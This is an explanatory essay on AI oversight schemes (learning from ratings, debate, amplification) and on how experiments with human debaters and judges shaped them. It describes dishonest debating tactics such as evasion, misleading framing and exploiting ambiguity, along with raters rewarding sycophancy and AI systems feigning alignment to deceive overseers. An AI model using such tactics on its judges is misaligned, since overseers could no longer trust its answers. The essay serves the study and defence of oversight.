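# How experiments with human participants changed theoretical proposals for overseeing AI

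## What oversight schemes ask of human judges

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that its supervisors cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Developers already train language models by having people compare outputs and training the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones, and researchers have proposed several schemes for when they cannot. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states the standard that all of these schemes must meet, which is that oversight stays reliable even when the overseer could not redo the reasoning under review.

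People serve as raters or judges in these schemes. A rater scores outputs or chooses between them, and a developer trains a model on the results. A judge decides which of two answers or arguments is better, often after hearing from debaters, who each argue for an answer and who know more or reason better than the judge. The debaters are AI systems in the proposals, but people have filled that role in many of the experiments since 2019.

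### Learning from ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the scheme in everyday use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied a version of it to Atari games and simulated robots. While the agent acted in its environment, contractors watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. At the same time, a second network, the reward model, learned to assign scores that predicted those choices, and the agent trained to maximise those scores. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

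Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to text. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers and then ranked model outputs. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the language model was trained to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

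The reward model needs some theory of how raters choose. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of two clips, the 2017 version takes the chance that a rater prefers A to be

exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

with one correction: one time in ten, the rater answers at random. Random answers pull every predicted choice towards fifty-fifty, but they do not change which clip comes out ahead, so enough data will wash them out. A mistake that most raters make in the same direction is a different matter. If they regularly prefer the more confident of two wrong answers, the formula has no way to treat this as error. It goes into the reward model as a preference, and the agent then trains to satisfy it.

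*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI in 2019, uses the example of a hired physicist to explain the problem with relying on lay judges. If the physicist is paid according to how good each answer looks to a layperson, careful work that the layperson cannot see earns nothing extra, so the pay rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Lay ratings would create the same incentive for an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics, even if they work well for today's weaker systems. The paper also cites a small real case in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the two-dimensional clip that the rater saw.

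*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which called for experiments with only human participants, lists several reasons raters can fail: cognitive and ethical biases, missing expertise, and questions that take more computation than a person can manage. It also suggests that asking people whether they prefer A or B may be less accurate than asking which they prefer in light of some argument. The difficulty is then getting good arguments to the raters.

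### Debate

In debate, as proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents argue for different answers before a less capable judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to some limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and the agents train by playing against copies of themselves, as programs do for chess and Go. The agents may also give the same answer, since no rule requires either to defend a falsehood.

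"AI safety via debate" illustrates its proposal with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would choose Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and a judge who stopped here would choose Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing further to say, she resigns and Bali wins. The debate ends when a debater gives up, rather than when the judge feels certain, because a judge who feels certain partway through may be wrong.

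The debate never mentioned beaches, cost, jet lag or the time of year. All the possible points and rebuttals form a tree that is far too large to show anyone, and the debate followed a single path through it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives a different path in its version of the example. Alice complains that Bali is too hot, and Bob replies that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. She then says Alaska is pleasant in summer, and he points out that it is January. The path the debate took is meant to count as evidence about the whole tree because Alice wanted to win and could have attacked Bali on any ground. If she is good at predicting which attacks will succeed, and she picked the passport, then the others would presumably have failed too.

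This inference depends on the debaters' skill. If Alice overlooks her best objection, Bali wins by default. The inference also depends on a rule that a debater who changes course loses, which would seem odd in ordinary conversation. If Alice responded to the suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should win, because his answer was enough to defeat Alaska.

The judge's task is modest. They must be able to rank two destinations once the relevant facts are out, and to see that getting a passport in two weeks answers the objection that it would arrive too late. They need not have thought of the passport themselves. Irving and colleagues rest the scheme on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

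### What a limited judge can settle

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The argument models the human judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. This program represents a judge who can do only a reasonable amount of careful checking.

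A judge who answers questions directly can handle the class P, the problems solvable in polynomial time. If one untrusted agent can give the judge a proposed solution to check, the judge can handle problems up to NP, the class whose solutions are easy to verify even when they are hard to find. Irving and colleagues place ordinary reinforcement learning at this level, because the agent may do things its supervisor cannot, provided the supervisor can recognise success. A judge who can also question that agent, choosing some of the questions at random, can handle problems up to PSPACE, the class that debate reaches below. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the PSPACE result for a single agent holds only for problems with a precise mathematical definition. It fails when the answer depends on human judgements that the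 judge can consult but nobody can write out as a program. Making two agents compete is a way around this obstacle.

Debate adds an opponent. Alice offers x, Bob replies with y, and the judge computes a verdict H(q, x, y) on question q. Alice can force a win exactly when there is some x such that, for every y, the verdict is in her favour. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. PSPACE contains NP, and complexity theorists believe it is much larger.

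Counting primes is an example of how a weak judge can do this. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 2^30, a little over a billion. The judge can test one number for primality but not a billion. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the counts must be too, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds, the dispute has shrunk to a single number, which the judge tests. If Bob plays well, he can defeat any false total, but he cannot defeat a true one.

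Those last two properties are called completeness, which means that honest true answers can win, and soundness, which means that false answers cannot. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define them using two probabilities, c above one half and s below it. When the right answer is yes, the honest debater must obtain a yes with probability at least c against every possible opponent. When the right answer is no, a debater arguing for yes must have at most probability s of obtaining a yes, whatever strategy they use.

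Two more classes come up in later theory:

- NEXP contains the problems whose answers have proofs that may be exponentially long, and Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe how debate reaches it through cross-examination, a rule that lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point.
- MA contains the problems that a fast judge can settle from one written proof with the help of random checks, and it is where Barnes and Christiano think debate ends up if the debaters themselves have only polynomial time.

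The PSPACE result assumes optimal play by ideal parties, and Irving and colleagues list the idealisations themselves. The agents have unlimited computing power, an assumption that later experiments with people strongly challenged. The judge is limited but never makes a mistake within those limits. Even if a winning honest strategy exists, training may not find it, and for this reason *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of the subject.

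The assumption about the judge deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the outcome of a debate can depend on very little judging. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to a step that is wrong. For a computation with about a million elementary steps, the judge needs to read roughly 23 bits, 20 to see where the second debater is pointing and 3 to check that step. This saves the judge a great deal of time, but an error in that single check leads the judge to the wrong answer on the whole question.

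Some theoretical proposals allow for human error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) allow human judgement to be random, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. Both treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that the protocol can query but not inspect. In the 2023 work, the oracle also helps define the correct answer, so a bias that all judges share would not count as a mistake, and the proofs do not protect against it.

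### Iterated amplification

Debate gets its arguments from an opponent. Iterated amplification gets them from a person who delegates. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a training loop with four parts:

1. A person receives a question, poses a series of subquestions to copies of the current model, reads the replies and writes an answer.
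2. A second model learns to imitate the person's choices, both the subquestions and the way of combining the replies.
3. This imitator, working with copies of the main model, answers many more questions than the person has time for.
4. The main model trains to give those answers directly, without the intermediate steps.

The loop then repeats. At first the model's replies are noise, so it learns only what the person can answer without help. The person can then use the model to answer slightly harder questions, the model learns those answers in turn, and the questions get harder with each round. If all goes well, the final model approximates what a very large team of copies of that person would conclude.

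One proposal uses the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Few people could judge this well at a glance, and waiting to see which system works would take a decade. But a person can ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each, then break those questions into smaller ones, such as how long passengers wait on a particular route. Someone still has to weigh cost against usefulness at the end, and the model is supposed to learn those value judgements along with the facts.

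Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Even a ten per cent improvement would be enough to learn from. The larger hypothesis behind this assumption is factored cognition, the idea that many small steps, each done with little context, can add up to an answer to a hard question. Their experiments could not test this hypothesis, because the five tasks were algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program took the place of the person. The training loop worked with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that program per task, whereas learning directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. They acknowledge that this result does not show whether people can divide up real questions.

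In theory, amplification and debate can solve about the same range of problems, since PSPACE can be defined through recursion of polynomial depth or games of polynomial length. But in amplification somebody has to think of the right subquestion, while in debate the opponent finds it and the judge only has to recognise that it matters.

### What the schemes assume about people

Mathematics cannot establish any of the following, and most of the experiments with human participants bear on one or more of them.

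- Honesty has the advantage. With a human judge, a debater telling the truth should beat an equally able one who is not. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion: an honest debater may need a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Chen and colleagues doubt the set-up itself, since nothing guarantees that the two models are equally able or that one of them is truthful.
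- Hard questions divide into steps that a person can check. Amplification needs this openly. Debate needs it as well, because the dispute has to shrink to something the judge can settle. The 2018 debate paper imagines a quarrel over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long, in which the judge must confirm an inference between terms they have never met.
- Help improves the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* offers the intuition of a threshold. Above some level of ability, a judge who hears arguments sheds biases and reaches answers they could not have found alone. Below it, skilled debaters learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and the judge may end up worse off than with no help at all.
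- Ratings track quality. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on this most directly, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that raters can favour sycophantic responses, those that flatter or agree with the user. The other schemes do not escape it. Human time is too expensive for a person to judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues expect a model of the judge to decide most of them, and that model learns from human verdicts just as a reward model learns from ratings.

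## Five views of what an experiment with people can show

Researchers disagree about how far an experiment with people can settle whether these assumptions hold. Some treat it as a rehearsal in which people stand in for machines that do not exist yet. Others use it to try to break a mechanism, to measure how much a mechanism helps, or to find out which of the theorists' assumptions are false. Sceptics doubt that success with weak systems is much evidence about dangerous ones. A researcher can hold more than one of these views, and Geoffrey Irving has done work that fits at least three.

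### People in the place of machines

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which Irving wrote with Amanda Askell in 2019, proposes testing debate with people in every role, as two debaters and a judge. AI systems of the time could not debate in ordinary language, so researchers could test AI debaters only on toy tasks, where problems with human judges might never appear. Irving and Askell call their approach a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, though their version does not hide the substitution.

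Such an experiment is meant to test whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. If experimenters picked debaters at random, honesty might win only because the liars were unskilled. The debaters therefore have to practise against each other, and the experimenters have to keep the winners. Even then, the debaters may have missed a better way of lying.

A usable task is also hard to find. The experimenters must know the right answer, the wrong one must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The judge needs something to check, and would have nothing in a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw. The setup should exclude cues, such as tone of voice, that would give away a human liar but not a machine. Some of these demands conflict. For example, experts who know enough to debate an interesting question may have no practice at defending a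 false answer to it.

Irving and Askell's informal trials show how easily a result can mislead. In one game, the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only one pixel from each debater at the end. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is easy for a person describing a real picture and hard for a person inventing one. A machine might invent details just as quickly. In another trial, two experts debated a question in complexity theory, and the lay judge picked the liar because of a misunderstanding that the honest debater never noticed. The experimenters let judges ask questions throughout the next debate, and every judge picked the honest side.

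Irving and Askell admit that carrying results over from human debaters to future AI debaters is "a hard ask". One reason they give for trying is that people will stay the same even if algorithms change. Another is that developers, unlike most social scientists, can train judges, remove those who do badly, and keep AI systems from answering the kinds of question that people judge poorly. Irving and Askell hope to find "superjudges", as Philip Tetlock's forecasting project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. They worry most that a scheme that does not work will appear to work in an experiment. They trust a negative result more than a positive one, because they expect alignment to get harder as systems become more capable.

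Language models can now argue fluently, so the original reason for using human debaters has lost much of its force. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, holds to a narrower version of the idea. The agenda in AISI's *Cognitive Science* calls for human participants where models cannot yet carry out a protocol. It asks researchers to:

- replicate the benefit of cross-examination, which more recent human debate experiments have left out
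- try prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol in which one side breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true
- find out whether small changes in the inputs to a protocol produce large changes in the result

Cross-examination is an awkward case for human stand-ins, because nobody can save a copy of a person.

### People as the subject

Some recent proposals avoid the problem of resemblance by studying people in roles that people will continue to hold. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that developers depend on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems, and that researchers have barely examined those judgements. They want a research programme on five bottlenecks. The examples below come from AISI's agenda and from a related workshop proposal by Voudouris,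 Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*.

- Biased and context-sensitive judgement: an irrelevant third option can change which of two others a person prefers.
- Plural and contested values: people and cultures differ in what they value, and values change over time.
- Limited attention and throughput: an auditor who sees almost nothing but harmless activity will struggle to stay alert for the rare failure.
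- Limited counterfactual reasoning: people have to decide what is right without being able to predict all the consequences.
- Expertise-limited verification: someone reading a model's code may be unable to tell whether it will run.

The workshop proposal also covers what human feedback measures. Psychologists have spent decades documenting distortions such as anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls a person's estimate towards it, but they have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text. AISI suggests experiments that would do so, in which researchers could give more weight to raters who express more confidence, let raters talk before they choose, or let them question the model.

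Experiments with people can measure systematic human error directly. They still need an independent way to know which outputs are good, and AISI's problem statement assumes that one exists in principle. That assumption is reasonable for computer code, but much less so for contested values, where experimenters can record disagreement without having correct answers to check against.

### Breaking the mechanism

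Barnes and colleagues also used human experts as stand-ins, but they wanted the experiment to fail in an informative way. They ran debates on tricky physics questions and checked whether the honest side won. If it won reliably, they planned to test the rules further with more debates, harder questions, outside attackers and perhaps a bounty. If it lost, they tried to state the problem precisely, wrote a rule to address it, made the rule practical for people to follow, and started again. They looked for questions that were "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", because those helped isolate the fault.

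The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They also wanted participants to come away feeling that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. They set the target this high because, in theory, honesty should win almost every time if an honest debater can always steer the dispute to the flaw in a false argument. A much lower rate suggests that dishonest debaters have some way to avoid being caught.

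The team had begun with a more conventional plan, in which crowd workers would judge written debates. The researchers would compare their accuracy with how well judges did before reading anything and after reading a single explanation for either the right or the wrong answer. The researchers worried that the workers were rushing. They then brought in very able judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question, but the debates still did not work reliably. Because failures were so easy to find, there was little point in estimating an average effect.

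On this view, a good negative result clearly explains why debate cannot work for some class of questions. At minimum, it gives one question and a dishonest strategy that reliably wins the debate about it. The loop eventually produced a result close to the ideal, the obfuscated-argument problem. Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised the general worry years before. The experiments added the finding that people arguing in ordinary language could often construct such arguments.

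A break of this kind is convincing no matter who finds it, because anyone can inspect the winning argument. A success would have been harder to interpret because the team mostly tested its rules on its own members and contractors. Outsiders would have had to repeat the result with judges and liars who had no part in writing the rules.

### Measuring against a baseline

Barnes and colleagues had dropped comparison with a baseline, but it became central to work at New York University and then at Anthropic. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) has in mind work such as a long public policy report that the person who requested it cannot judge. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman hopes that every answer people rely on will be based on something a human fully understood. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a project that built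 on the New York University agenda.

In the typical experiment, some judges answer a two-choice question after a debate. Others answer after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Researchers use the difference in accuracy to estimate how much debate helps.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes the best argument for this approach. A finding that some form of debate is reliable 90 per cent of the time may hold only for the simple tasks in the experiment, but a finding that one form is reliably better than another is more likely to hold for advanced systems, and developers could still use it to choose between them. A baseline also keeps researchers from overestimating how much debate helps, since 90 per cent accuracy means little if the judges would have reached 88 per cent alone.

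Detecting a modest improvement requires a large sample. If debate raises judges' accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent, an experiment needs about 330 independent judgements in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of significance. Refuting a claim of near-perfect reliability takes far fewer. Judges who are right only 65 per cent of the time have a little over a one per cent chance of getting ten debates in a row right, so ten debates will almost certainly reveal at least one error. Confirming such a claim takes more debates, but 29 correct verdicts in a row would rule out a true rate below 90 per cent at the same threshold. Real experiments need larger samples than these because they reuse questions and debaters, so their verdicts are not independent.

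### The 2025 exchange on standards

Barnes, Irving and Jacob Pfau, a researcher at AISI, discussed this trade-off publicly in 2025, after the release of prover-estimator debate. Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that break questions into parts. She was more excited about making debate protocols work in practice than about pure theory, though she thought a mixture of the two could help.

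Irving agreed that more human experiments were needed and called the scalable oversight experiments done since Barnes's "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Barnes replied that she favoured informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. She wanted experimenters to ask whether a protocol gets the right answer with very high reliability. If they ask only whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, they need many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving said he had recently told Pfau that this was what set Barnes's experiments apart.

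Irving's later preference for an absolute standard is compatible with his 2019 argument that relative accuracy may be enough, because the two standards serve different purposes. A relative result helps a developer choose between two schemes, but it can hide a strategy that beats both, such as obfuscated arguments, particularly if the debaters lacked the time and skill needed to find it.

Pfau thought experience with current models already gave good reason to expect that they would generalise usably from questions with checkable answers to looser ones. For him, the important question was therefore how many resources it would take to use debate in training to make that generalisation more reliable. He also suggested a test in which the debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, which the judge cannot see, and argue about whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can describe a different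 but correct proof, so the judge has to rely on arguments about which proof would be natural in a textbook. This resembles the judgement that research advice calls for, but the question has a known answer.

### Guarantees from theory

Even a good experiment samples only a few debaters and a few questions, and some researchers want an assurance that no sample can give. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described Christiano's standard as, roughly, assuming that a scheme will not be safe unless there is an argument in advance that it should be. Researchers who work this way make pessimistic assumptions on purpose. For example, if several ways of generalising fit a model's training data equally well, they assume that the model will adopt the worst. Cotra thought that Christiano's goal was probably impossible and that a less strict standard might be enough in practice.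 Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, also doubted that it was possible, but he expected researchers to learn a good deal from trying.

Another reason to want theory is that some arguments may be too long to write out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers how much longer a computation becomes when it is expanded from a short form that an AI system can judge into one where a person can check every step. If the length is squared, a million steps become a trillion. Even the AI system may be unable to write that many, so a protocol has to use the short version as a guide to a few places in the long one. No experiment can test such a protocol against the complete argument, because nobody can produce it.

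Barnes and Christiano think the limits of debaters' computing power caused serious trouble in debates between people, though they acknowledge that the concern might seem academic. Later theorists dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. Prover-estimator debate does without it, but showing that honest answers can win requires arguments that do not depend on tiny changes in probability. Several independent pieces of evidence would make an argument stable in this way, so experiments still need to test whether judges can tell if pieces of evidence are independent.

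In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau turns this division of labour into a research plan. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and Pfau describes breaking such arguments into components that researchers can test. One component will always concern people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that existing protocols assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. But experts may disagree about some subtasks, such as deciding how much a particular experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is scheming. Breaking up the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. How far that is true of alignment research is an open question that a proof cannot answer.

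Theorists do not always look to human experiments for facts. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may sometimes have to trust what a model has learned from data, without an argument they can check. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be better than human experiments for studying when such trust is justified.

### Why safe successes may not carry over

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the sceptical case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence. He accepts that researchers can learn a great deal from weak systems. But he argues that they must get alignment right on the first try with a system able to kill everyone, since nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. In his view, training by trial and error is possible only where errors are survivable, so whatever a system learns this way must still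 hold under dangerous conditions that were absent from training.

Yudkowsky expects this change of conditions to be drastic. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks, so new problems can appear, and old ones that a first patch seemed to fix can return. One such problem is a system that changes its outward behaviour to look aligned. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, then around half the alignment problems of a superintelligence first appear after systems have begun to deceive their overseers. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this sounds hard, because they would have to predict all of the problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the real versions.

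Paying a person to lie in a debate lets researchers study one predicted problem, dishonest argument, on a small scale in the laboratory before machines are dangerous. But it does not reproduce an opponent who understands the judge far better than any human liar could.

In 2021 Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to Cotra's proposal to align "narrowly superhuman" models, those that already outperform some group of people at a task. Part of her proposal was sandwiching, which tests whether non-experts with a model's help can match experts, who only check the result. Cotra assumed at the outset that methods that worked on these models had a good chance of continuing to work. Yudkowsky wanted that assumption carefully hedged. A method might work only while the AI was too weak to model human psychology in detail, or only with a little optimisation, when later systems would use much more. He asked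 researchers to list the conditions in an experiment that might be necessary for its success.

He did find it somewhat interesting to test whether a system can avoid fooling people who are easy to fool, using people who are harder to fool as a check. The check would count only if researchers did not try too many times and the system could not fool the checkers too. He also agreed with Cotra that it is better to encounter serious problems while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

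Hubinger objected that someone trying to make a model give good medical advice will spend much of the effort on details of medicine and may learn little about alignment, just as a programmer who relies on tricks specific to Go learns little about AI in general. Cotra answered that usefulness mattered only as a sign that researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and that they should skip the product engineering.

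Yudkowsky's sceptical argument gives much more reason to doubt successes than failures. If an honest expert cannot beat a dishonest one before a human judge, nothing in *AGI Ruin* suggests that the honest side will do better when the liar is superhuman. Irving and Askell also found negative results easier to believe. Yudkowsky's warning about patches applies most strongly to the loop that Barnes and colleagues used, since a rule that stops every human liar may stop only the strategies that humans can think of. But his argument applies to any test under safe conditions, including tests on machines, so it gives no particular reason to prefer tests on machines to experiments with people.

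### Where the views part

Several of these disagreements depend on facts about people. One is whether honest debaters beat dishonest ones at all. Another is how often honest debaters lose to arguments with hidden flaws, and whether new rules can prevent it, which matters to anyone choosing between repairing debate by trial and error and rebuilding it from theory. The theorists' approach also requires that hard questions can be divided into steps that a person can judge correctly. Those who measure against baselines have to show that debate helps a judge more than a single adviser does, and that people can oversee an AI system that is usually right without accepting its occasional errors. Every scheme that trains on human verdicts depends on what ratings measure. The views differ most on superhuman systems. Irving and Askell expect knowledge about human judges to still apply, at least in part,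 while Yudkowsky expects the hardest problems to appear only once the systems are dangerous.

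## Does honesty win debates between people?

Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving tried to answer this question at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. In their first debates, two people took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were to read the transcripts and pick a winner. Barnes and colleagues planned two baselines, judges' unaided answers and their answers after reading a single explanation, and expected the second to be harder to beat.

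The researchers dropped the plan partly because the workers hurried, but mainly because even capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably pick the honest side. The dishonest debater often steered the dispute away from the flaw in their own argument.

The team then set its target of more than 90 per cent correct verdicts, each reached within ten minutes. It began repeatedly running debates, finding a way that honesty lost, and writing a rule against it. Barnes later told Daniel Filan, in a 2021 interview for his podcast, that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work, which she described as fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models and played to win.

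The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics because the judge has to follow unfamiliar concepts, as a person overseeing a superhuman system would.

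The team struggled to find good questions. Attentive judges had to get them wrong often, debaters had to get them right, and no single decisive argument could settle them. The team gave up on a puzzle about slinkies because videos showed what happens but nobody could find a compelling explanation of why. Several other questions failed because their wording allowed a different answer, so the dishonest case turned out to be quite reasonable when someone wrote it out.

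### Evasion and misleading frames

In one free-text debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the iceberg's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant, to gain time, and adding a question of their own. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections a debater had answered, and in many debates both sides ended up repeating the most appealing parts of their arguments.

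Barnes explained to Filan that closer reading would not have been enough, because if two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a listener who does not understand the problem cannot tell which accusation to look into. The debaters can tell, so the team wanted rules that would use their knowledge.

Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then list objections to the other's argument. A debater who receives an objection can either challenge it or concede it, which makes it part of their argument. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. This continues until no challenged objection remains or the debate reaches a limit on rounds. The judge then decides the final round, and whoever wins it wins the debate. To be conservative, they let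 the dishonest side choose which objection to pursue.

The researchers also told judges to assume that exactly one debater was honest throughout. Clear evidence of a lie therefore settled the debate, and judges could assume that any claim both debaters accepted was true. Spotting one lie is much easier than weighing two long arguments about physics. In theory, the instruction does no harm even when both debaters are lying, because honesty is the optimal strategy as long as it beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. The team was less sure that the instruction would be harmless in training. A judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a model no credit for becoming somewhat more honest, so the model may never learn to be completely honest.

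Debating in rounds did not help when the dishonest debater framed the problem misleadingly. That debater could break the problem up in the wrong way and then make only true claims, so the honest debater had no false claim to attack. The team also noticed that the honest debater did worse when the dishonest one presented a case and the honest one could only criticise it. This is one reason both debaters write at the same time, and why each has to present a case as well as criticise the other's.

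By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had added a more direct fix called meta-debate. Every round included an extra question about which overall answer was better, given all the questions and answers in that round. If the claims were true but together gave a misleading picture, the honest debater could pursue that question and explain why. Barnes and Christiano also stopped asking judges whether a statement was true and had debaters argue about which of two answers to a question was better, because some statements, such as "The King of France is bald", have no obvious truth value.

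### Ambiguity and the iceberg

Narrowing a debate to one small claim made ambiguity worse. A 250-character claim can mean several things out of context, and a dishonest debater can pick whichever meaning is convenient.

An ambiguous word can hide an error even in simple counting. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, by counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is right if "between" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the only prime in that range is 7. The debater can defend the false total only until someone makes them choose one meaning.

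In general, the debater argues that X is true and that X leads to Y, but X is ambiguous. On one reading it is true but does not lead to Y, and on another it leads to Y but is false. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Judges could not simply rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters had the same 250-character limit and were ambiguous too.

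The team's main example is an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so no water spills when the air escapes. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg would then sink lower and displace more water, making the tub overflow.

The trick is easier to see with made-up numbers. Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and has a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres, and the bubble adds another 500, all of it below the waterline. The iceberg has to displace 900 cubic centimetres of water to float, and it does so with 500 of air and 400 of ice. When the air escapes, water fills the hollow. The ice now has to displace all 900 itself, so it sinks until 900 of its 1,000 cubic centimetres are under water. The displacement of the ice has risen from 400 to 900, while the displacement of the whole iceberg,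 including the air, has stayed at 900.

If the honest debater objects that a rise in displacement need not make the water spill, the dishonest debater can say they meant total displacement, and a rise in the total would make a full tub overflow. If the honest debater objects that displacement does not rise, the dishonest debater can say they meant displacement by the ice alone. Both replies are correct, but they rely on different meanings of "displacement". An honest debater could try to point this out, and Barnes and colleagues thought that might sometimes work, but it did not work reliably within the character limit. "Weight" was also ambiguous, since it could mean mass times gravity or the force with which the iceberg presses down, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air holds it up a little.

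Barnes's first idea was to make debaters write down, before the debate began, every claim they might need. She dropped it because nobody can prepare for every question a hostile opponent might ask. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. She suggested questioning a version of the debater that did not know what came later in the debate.

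This became cross-examination, in which a statement means whatever its writer would have said it meant right after writing it. The opponent can question a copy of the writer saved at that moment and show the exchange to the judge in place of an argument. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters. The copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot tell which meaning would be convenient.

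In the iceberg debate, it is enough to ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or the volume of ice only.

- If the copy answers "ice only", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling, since the total need not have increased.
- If the copy answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air does not sink with the ice but escapes.
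- If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the refusal to the judge as evasion.
- If the copy's answer varies, the honest debater can ask about ten times and show the judge two answers that contradict each other.

Barnes and colleagues thought debaters might still defeat the rule by mixing evasion and inconsistency. Their general argument against this, which they called "hand-wavy", was that a debater needs specific claims to make progress and cannot use a claim that their own copy declined to endorse.

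### How an ambiguous iceberg led to a theorem

Ordinary debate cannot settle questions beyond PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This is because a computer could in principle work out who wins under perfect play by searching the possible exchanges one at a time, using only about as much memory as one transcript takes. Within a debate, the same limit appears as ambiguity when the debaters have to discuss something too large to describe in the transcript.

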